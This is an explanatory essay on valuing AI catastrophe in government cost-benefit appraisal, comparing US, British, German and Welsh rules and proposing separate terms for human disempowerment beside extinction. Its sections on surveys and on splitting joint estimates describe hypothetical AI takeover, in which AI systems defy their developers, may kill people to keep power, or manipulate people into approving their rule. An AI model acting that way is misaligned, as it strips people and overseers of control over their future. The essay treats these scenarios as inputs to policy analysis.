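The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, sets the rules for analysing federal regulations in Circular A-4 and spending programmes in Circular A-94. Circular A-4 would apply to a rule requiring companies to test their AI systems, and A-94 to a federal research budget.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 requires agencies to discount at both 3% and 7%. The lower rate reflects what savers had earned on government bonds, and the higher rate reflects the pre-tax return on private capital. A dollar due in 100 years is worth 5.2 cents today at 3% and about a tenth of a cent at 7%.

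OMB accepted in 2003 that people's impatience about their own consumption may be a poor guide to choices between generations. If a rule has important effects on later generations, an agency may add a third calculation at a lower but positive discount rate. OMB cited estimates between 1% and 3%, and at 1% a dollar 100 years from now is worth 37 cents today. But this calculation is optional, so officials may see results only at the two standard rates.

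In November 2023, OMB replaced its 3% and 7% discount rates with a default of 2% and allowed lower rates for the distant future. At a constant 2%, a dollar of benefit 100 years from now is worth about 14 cents today. For rules that displace private investment, analysts were to adjust the costs directly instead of using a 7% rate. The revision also gave agencies more room to count effects on people in other countries.

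The new version lasted little more than a year. In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 circular. The Department of Health and Human Services uses the 3% and 7% rates in its standard values for 2026.

American analysts therefore now use higher discount rates than British analysts do, and have no official schedule of rates that decline over time. Under the 2003 circular, they also focus on effects on US citizens and residents and report any effects abroad separately, so the main calculation would leave out most victims of human extinction.

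The same executive order makes comparing costs and benefits less decisive. For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the order limits the total cost of new rules whatever their benefits. An agency that wanted to require AI safety tests might have to find ten other rules to cut, even if the tests were worth far more than they cost. The order has a national security exemption that might cover some AI rules.

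### American rules for effects without a price

Under Circular A-4, agencies express benefits in dollars where they can. Where they can't, they report physical quantities, such as the number of illnesses prevented, and describe what they can't count. If the unpriced benefits could change the conclusion, OMB recommends a break-even analysis, which means calculating how large those benefits would have to be for the rule to be worthwhile.

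This approach works quite well for AI. Suppose a testing rule costs $1 billion a year. With 330 million Americans and a VSL of $10 million, it breaks even if it lowers each person's yearly risk of death by

$1 billion ÷ (330 million × $10 million) ≈ 1 in 3.3 million

Officials still have to judge whether the tests would achieve this, but they don't have to give a precise estimate. They could then list preventing the loss of later generations as an unpriced benefit. If the rule came close to breaking even without it, that benefit might be enough to justify the rule.

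Agencies also have some freedom to choose which effects they price. EPA stopped valuing the health benefits of cutting some air pollution, but its decision did not apply to other departments, and HHS and the Department of Transportation still publish values for preventing a death. EPA complained of false precision, but the usual remedy for that under Circular A-4 is to report a range. If an agency applied EPA's reasoning to AI, where risk estimates are far less certain than those for air pollution, it would put no dollar value on preventing a catastrophe.

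Climate policy shows how much the official treatment of later generations can change. In 2023 EPA estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause about $120 of damage at a near-term discount rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. Much of that damage falls on people not yet born. In May 2025 OMB told agencies to stop putting a monetary value on emissions unless the law plainly required it. Leaving out the benefit of lower emissions has the same effect on an agency's total as valuing it at zero, whatever the discount rate.

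### Germany and Wales

Germany's Federal Environment Agency publishes two values for climate damage instead of choosing how much weight to give later generations. In its 2020 guidance, the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was €195 with pure time preference at 1% a year and €680 with it at zero. Publishing both lets users see that this ethical choice multiplies the result by about three and a half. The approach is close to the test that Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to drop. It leaves the decision to the reader, so a department could pick whichever value suits its project. Both values omit damage that nobody has managed to price.

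In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to try to meet present needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. This legal duty applies whether or not anyone can put a price on the harm. An independent commissioner can review what public bodies do and make recommendations, and a body that rejects a recommendation must publish its reasons.

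The commissioner opposed a plan for a new motorway around Newport, partly because of its effects on later generations. After a long inquiry, a planning inspector recommended building it. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the plan, citing its cost and giving more weight to the damage to wildlife and the landscape than the inspector had.

It's hard to tell how much the Act contributed, since Drakeford said he would have rejected the road on cost alone. A duty like this could make a government explain why it had neglected a threat to people not yet born, such as one from AI, but it would not help the government choose between spending £10 million and £10 billion, because the Act contains no measure of how much protection is enough.

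## Harms other than death and the case for separate terms

Suppose that by 2045 companies and governments have handed their important decisions to AI systems, one at a time, because those that kept slower human managers fell behind their rivals. People still vote, but the winners can't change anything that matters, and nobody can switch the systems off. No one has died, and incomes have risen. For a country of 100 million people, the usual calculation with the value of a statistical life (VSL) is

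100 million people × 0 deaths per person × $10 million = $0

If the systems had also cured some cancers, the result would be a large gain.

Growiec and Prettner think people might well give up control in this way. They expect the change to be irreversible, because AI's abilities would keep growing faster than people's. They count it as an existential catastrophe if it locks the survivors into a drastically worse state, but not everyone would describe such a comfortable version that way. Someone who mostly wants health and leisure might welcome it, while someone else might think nothing worth protecting was left. An analyst who enters zero for this loss is adopting the first person's view, probably without noticing.

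### Surveys that join extinction and disempowerment

The best-known surveys of AI researchers don't separate this outcome from extinction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the survey that Jones cites, Grace and colleagues asked about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". All three versions of the question include both outcomes, but the heading above the results mentions only extinction.

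Researchers still use this wording. AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says the median answer to the general question had risen from 5% to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, but warns against taking these numbers as the chance of extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question for the audience of an event at Harvard, whose mean answer beforehand was 50.5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question to 241 language models, but thinks their answers probably echo published surveys.

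News reports can also fail to distinguish death from loss of control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Christiano treats death as a possible consequence of losing control. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment improves, and says "most people could die" if that happens.

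Questions about extinction alone tend to get lower estimates. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes a forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave an average of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100. But the tournament had different participants and a fixed deadline, so subtracting 3% from an estimate for extinction or disempowerment would not give the risk of disempowerment.

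### Splitting a joint estimate

An analyst who has only a joint estimate needs to know how many people would die if AI took control. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by AI systems that defy their developers would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill, on average, about half of all people now alive.

Greenblatt expects many survivors because keeping people alive would take very little of a powerful AI's resources, probably less than a billionth of what it could eventually reach. He thinks an AI is about 85% likely to have at least a slight reason to keep them alive. One reader who accepted most of the reasoning put that chance at 10% to 15%, which would make extinction much more likely. Greenblatt also notes that killing people might make it easier for an AI to seize or keep power. He calls his notes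 low-effort, so the split is only an illustration.

Suppose a programme lowers the risk of such a takeover by 0.1 percentage points. For each person, the benefit is

- **If the analyst treats it all as a risk of death:** 0.1% × $10 million = $10,000
- **With Greenblatt's split:** 0.05% × $10 million = $5,000, plus a 0.05-point cut in the risk of surviving without control

If surviving without control is 30% as bad as death, the last part is worth $1,500 and the total is $6,500. Treating the whole risk as death doubles the expected deaths and ignores what survivors lose. It also counts four times as many prevented births as it should, since only a quarter of takeovers end in extinction. The same problem affects Shulman and Thornley's use of Ord's estimate.

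Other forecasts combine even more kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause one by 2030. At $10 million per life, a million deaths amount to $10 trillion, a hundred times the threshold for financial losses. The damage to democracy is not quantified.

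In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The takeover in the opening example might not count as such an event, because nobody dies and the economy grows.

The timing of a harm also affects who bears it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares 11 people who were worried about AI with 11 sceptics. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When the question covered the next thousand years and also included severe population decline and very low self-reported wellbeing, the medians were 40% and 30%. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics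 by 2450. If the sceptics' date is right, nobody alive today would live under AI control, and the whole loss would fall on later generations.

### Illness, dread and existence value

Government analysts already value some harms other than death. The US Department of Transportation values injuries as a fraction of the VSL, from 0.3% for a minor injury to 10.5% for a serious one and 59.3% for a critical one. Health economists often use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply each year of life by a weight for health, usually between 0 for death and 1 for full health. An illness that lowers the weight from 1 to 0.8 for five years means a loss of one QALY. The US Department of Health and Human Services values a year of life at $611,000. At that value, preventing the illness is worth $611,000 before discounting.

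These methods can value injuries from a cyberattack on hospitals, but they mostly miss a loss of control. Researchers often set the health weight with the EQ-5D questionnaire, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. A healthy, cheerful person under permanent AI rule would get the top score, and the takeover would count as a gain in QALYs if the AI cured arthritis. Another questionnaire, ICECAP-A, includes independence, but it measures whether people can run their own lives, not whether they have a say in how society is run.

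A premium for dreaded deaths doesn't account for harms other than death either. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has valued preventing a death from cancer at twice as much as other deaths, partly because people fear cancer more. An analyst could double the VSL for deaths in an AI takeover, but the estimated harm would still be zero if nobody died.

Existence value is what people would pay to know that something exists, even if they never use it. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, Richard Carson and colleagues asked American households what they would pay to prevent another such spill. The median household would make a one-time payment of about $31, which added up to about $2.8 billion nationwide. Most of these people would never visit the coast.

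Researchers could use the same method to ask what people would pay to keep humanity in charge of its future. If 130 million American households would each pay $100, the total would be $13 billion. Like any altruistic willingness to pay (WTP), this total would not measure what later people could lose. Many respondents would also be thinking of their own freedom, so an analyst who added the $13 billion to a separate entry for present people's disempowerment would count part of that loss twice.

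These gaps also matter for less extreme harms. Much of what AI researchers worry about would barely affect a count of deaths. In the 2024 survey that Portfolio describes, 83% of AI researchers considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, around 70% said the same of authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations, and 46% said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cautions that respondents may call something concerning because it is likely, because it is terrible, or both.

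### What people pay for freedom

There have been a few attempts to put a price on liberty. David Abrams and Chris Rohlfs (2011) used a bail experiment in Philadelphia to estimate that a typical defendant would pay roughly $1,000 for 90 days of freedom, or about $4,000 a year. US federal law sets compensation for wrongful imprisonment much higher, at up to $50,000 a year, or up to $100,000 for each year on death row.

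Over 40 years, the bail estimate adds up to about $160,000, or 1.6% of a VSL of $10 million, while the compensation of $50,000 a year adds up to $2 million, or 20%. One reason for the gap is that the defendants were mostly poor, which limited what they could pay but not what they would have accepted for losing their freedom. Neither number fits AI takeover well, because jail temporarily takes away nearly all everyday freedoms, whereas disempowerment might leave people free to live where they like but permanently take away their power over collective decisions.

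People sometimes risk their lives for freedom. About 100 people died trying to escape across the Berlin Wall between 1961 and 1989, and around 5,000 got across. Leaving aside the many who were arrested, those who tried faced about a 2% risk of death. They may have valued escape much more than that risk suggests, but they were a small, unusually determined group, and many wanted to earn more or rejoin their families.

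There is less evidence about self-government. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer (2000) found that people in Swiss cantons with more direct democracy were happier, and that foreign residents, who could not vote, benefited less. Dorn and colleagues (2008) found no robust link after accounting for religion and language. In laboratory experiments by Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), most people would give up some money to keep control of a decision, but the decisions involved small sums in a game.

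An analyst could also value disempowerment using surveys of life satisfaction. British Treasury guidance from 2021 values one point on a scale from 0 to 10 at £13,000 per person per year. If disempowerment lowered satisfaction by one point for 40 years, the loss would be £520,000, about a quarter of the roughly £2 million that British appraisals use for preventing a death. But nobody knows how much satisfaction would fall, or whether it would fall at all. People might get used to AI rule, or the AI might manipulate them into approving of it. Redwood Research counts the extreme case, in which an AI rewires people's brains so that they approve, as equivalent to death.

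Everyday choices about AI would be a particularly misleading guide to how much people value human control. Each company may have good reasons to let an AI take over its purchasing, because its own choice barely affects who controls the economy. An analyst who relied on such choices would probably conclude that people would give up human control for slightly cheaper goods.

A more direct method is the standard gamble, which health economists use to value illnesses. Researchers could describe a life under permanent AI control and ask people what risk of death they would accept to escape it. If someone would accept at most a 30% risk, disempowerment is 30% as bad as death for that person. Answers would depend heavily on the description, since people might accept a 2% risk to escape a comfortable life under a kindly AI and a 90% risk to escape a police state.

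### Keeping options open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the case for waiting before an irreversible decision in a 1974 paper about developing wild land, and the French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Suppose a government can hand control of the economy to an AI permanently now, or decide in ten years. Handing it over now brings a benefit of 6 during the decade. After that, there is a 70% chance that the arrangement is worth 20 and a 30% chance that it leads to a loss of 30. If the government waits, it will learn which of these is true before it decides:

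- **Hand over now:** 6 + 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 11
- **Wait and hand over only if it would go well:** 0.7 × 20 = 14

An analyst who ignored the chance to learn would value waiting at only 5, the average later value. Arrow and Fisher called the 9 this leaves out quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the calculation uses only averages.

This is a good argument for avoiding permanent commitments while people are still learning about AI, but it doesn't show how bad disempowerment is. If the analyst enters the bad outcome as 0 instead of −30, handing over now is worth 20 and waiting is still worth 14. The analyst therefore has to decide how bad losing control would be before using option value to guard against it.

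Waiting is also worth much less if a rival country hands over control anyway. Its effects can be irreversible too, since some people may die before AI produces the cures they need. An analyst would have to subtract those deaths from the 14.

### Using break-even analysis

Break-even analysis avoids the need to choose an exact value for disempowerment. If q is the badness of disempowerment as a share of the badness of death, a programme breaks even for present people when

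cost = number of people × VSL × (cut in risk of death + q × cut in risk of disempowerment)

The earlier testing rule costs $1 billion a year and covers 330 million Americans. Suppose it lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 10 million and the yearly risk of disempowerment by 1 in a million. With a VSL of $10 million, the avoided deaths are worth $330 million a year, so the rule needs another $670 million in benefits to break even. The lower risk of disempowerment would be worth $3.3 billion at q = 100%, so the rule breaks even if q is about 20%.

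Officials then only have to decide whether permanent disempowerment is at least a fifth as bad as death. Many people who couldn't defend a precise value would readily say yes. The US Department of Justice used a similar approach in 2012 for a rule against sexual abuse in prisons, a harm with no market price.

The weakness is that the agency may not know the size of the risk reduction any better than it knows q. If the rule lowers the risk of disempowerment by just 1 in 10 million, it breaks even only if disempowerment is twice as bad as death. Break-even analysis is most useful when the agency knows roughly what a measure would achieve, and for AI it usually doesn't. The agency should therefore publish the break-even value of q for several possible reductions in risk.

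### When to add a separate term

Adding terms for every loss people can think of would count some of them twice. Before adding one, an analyst should ask who bears the loss, whether those people were in the sample from which the WTP estimate came, whether they had this loss in mind, and whether it is already in the discount rate or in altruistic WTP. For a VSL based on wages, the answers are:

| Loss | In the sample? | In mind? | Already counted elsewhere? | Separate term? |
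|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive | Mostly | Yes | No | No, the VSL covers them |
| Disempowerment of people now alive | Mostly | No | No | Yes |
| Disempowerment of later people | No | No | Partly, if the analyst adds altruistic WTP | Yes, after checking for overlap |
| Births that extinction would prevent | No | No | Partly, if the analyst adds altruistic WTP | Yes, for anyone who considers them a loss |

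Which harms need separate terms depends on the source of the WTP estimate. If a survey asked people what they would pay to prevent "an AI catastrophe", some might think of their own deaths, others of their grandchildren, and others of living under the control of machines. Their payments might already cover some of each loss, so adding a full separate term for each would count part of those losses twice. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking each group of respondents about a single, specific outcome.

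A catastrophic-risk term in the discount rate can't replace a future-generations term, though it may seem to cover extinction already. Such a hazard rate only reduces the value of later benefits and doesn't count the absence of later people as a loss. The British Treasury uses such a term, L, and asked Freeman and Groom whether it still accounted correctly for catastrophic risk.

An analyst can still count the extinction hazard twice, by including it in the discount rate and also multiplying benefits by the chance that humanity survives. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, counted once, reduces the value of a benefit in 200 years by about 18%. Counting it twice reduces the value by about 33%. This error makes later people's interests look too small, while double counting altruism has the opposite effect.

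### A worked appraisal

Suppose a country of 100 million people is considering a programme that lowers its risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and its risk of disempowerment by 0.2 points. Disempowerment here means that people stay alive, so the two risks don't overlap. The VSL is $10 million, and disempowerment is 30% as bad as death. For people now alive, the entries are

- **Extinction:** 100 million × 0.1% × $10 million = $1 trillion
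- **Disempowerment:** 100 million × 0.2% × 30% × $10 million = $0.6 trillion

This is $16,000 per person. People who could spread the payment over 20 years would pay almost that much, so the correction for large risks is small.

Now add one later population of the same size. Following Jones, the analyst values each later life at twice the VSL, or $20 million. The result is

| | Extinction | Disempowerment |
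|---|---|---|
| People now alive | $1 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| One later population | $2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

The total is $4.8 trillion, and a calculation that counted only present deaths would have found $1 trillion. The next table changes one assumption at a time, with all amounts in trillions of dollars:

| Assumption | Present, extinction | Present, disempowerment | Later, extinction | Later, disempowerment | Total |
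|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Prevented births are no loss | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Disempowerment is 5% as bad as death | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| Disempowerment is as bad as death | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Later lives lose 3% of their value a year for 50 years | 1 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 2.3 |
| Ten later populations | 1 | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 33.6 |
| The whole 0.3 points is extinction risk | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
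| The programme is a tenth as effective | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

The second row matters for the dispute in population ethics because someone who thinks that preventing births harms nobody can drop the $2 trillion for prevented births, but must still account for the harm to later people who are born and live without control of their future. If the programme cost $2 trillion, it would fail when only present people count, since their benefit is $1.6 trillion. It would pass once the analyst included later people's disempowerment, even with no value for prevented births.

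The bottom row shows that all the entries depend on how much the programme lowers the risk. The row above it shows that the total nearly doubles if the analyst misreads a joint survey answer as the risk of extinction. The government might then choose measures that prevent deaths but do nothing to keep people in control.

Some policies might reduce one of these risks but increase the other. Suppose a worldwide surveillance system, run by AI, would lower extinction risk by 0.1 points because nobody could secretly build a weapon, but would raise the risk of permanent disempowerment by 0.4 points. If only deaths are counted, the system benefits present people by $1 trillion. If disempowerment is counted as 30% as bad as death, the added risk costs them $1.2 trillion, so the system makes them worse off by $0.2 trillion. Disempowerment needs a separate entry more because of choices like this than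 because of decisions about the size of a research budget.

The entries for present and later people also differ because present people might pay their $1.6 trillion, but nobody can collect $3.2 trillion from people not yet born. If the programme cost $4 trillion, each person alive today would pay $40,000 for a benefit worth $16,000 to them. The total benefit of $4.8 trillion exceeds the cost on these assumptions, but that doesn't establish that a government may charge each person $40,000, so the two rows should be reported separately.

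### Objections to separate terms

One objection is that these figures are falsely precise. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question. If estimates of the cut in risk varied that much, the $1 trillion entry could become $1 million. AI researchers are probably less easily swayed, but the difference between $4.8 trillion and $5 trillion is still not meaningful.

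This uncertainty is a good reason to publish ranges rather than leave the terms out. Omitting disempowerment in effect sets q to exactly 0%, which is as precise as 30% and much harder to defend. The uncertainty also affects present deaths, so it can't justify including only those.

Political discretion is a more serious worry. A department that wants a project approved could raise q or add another later population until the benefits exceed the cost. Ministers might also describe any loss of power as disempowerment, including a rival country's lead in AI or a possible election defeat. A central body such as a finance ministry could limit this discretion by defining the outcome narrowly and setting one range of values for all departments. The choice of range would still be political, but ministers would have to make it openly and couldn't change it for each project.

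Double counting is the easiest of these problems to fix. Analysts can find the most obvious cases by asking the questions about the sample and the discount rate. Quasi-option value can also be double counted. It belongs in the comparison between acting now and waiting, so an analyst who also added the 9 from the earlier example to the harm of disempowerment would count the value of being able to change course twice.

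### Alternatives to adding money

Instead of putting a monetary value on disempowerment, a government could forbid any policy that raises its yearly probability above some limit. This respects the view that people have a right not to lose control of their future, however much they are compensated. It also prevents higher incomes from offsetting the loss. But no AI policy has zero risk, so somebody must choose the limit, and a strict limit treats similar risks very differently. If the limit is 0.1%, lowering the risk from 0.11% to 0.1% is compulsory whatever it costs, while lowering it from 0.1% to 0.05% is given no value. If the government also set a limit on extinction risk, it might be unable to meet both limits, as the surveillance example suggests.

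A social welfare function ranks outcomes by people's wellbeing without converting it into money. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has argued for versions that give extra weight to people who are badly off. Suppose a person would have a lifetime wellbeing of 80, or 40 after an early death. Disempowerment takes away 30% of the remaining 40, which leaves 68. If the function adds up the square roots of people's wellbeing, the losses are

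- **Early death:** √80 − √40 ≈ 2.62
- **Disempowerment:** √80 − √68 ≈ 0.70

Disempowerment is then about 27% as bad as death instead of 30%, because death leaves the person worse off overall and the function gives more weight to the worse off. This method has a clear advantage over WTP because it counts a rich person's freedom no more than a poor person's. Someone must still decide how much disempowerment lowers wellbeing and whether prevented births are a loss.

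The simplest alternative is to report each effect separately, without adding them up. The programme above is expected to prevent 100,000 deaths and spare 200,000 people now alive from disempowerment. It is also expected to allow 100,000 later lives that extinction would have ruled out, and to spare 200,000 later people from disempowerment. Ministers would see these numbers next to the cost, and someone who rejects the 30% or the $20 million could still use them.

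Separate reporting leaves the weighing to ministers, who may do it inconsistently. They might approve a measure that is worthwhile only if disempowerment is at least 15% as bad as death, then reject one that needs only 5%. Unless something else distinguishes the two measures, the decisions can't both be right. If an agency published the break-even value of q for every decision, such conflicts would be easy to find, and after a few years people could infer from the record roughly what value the government had been using.
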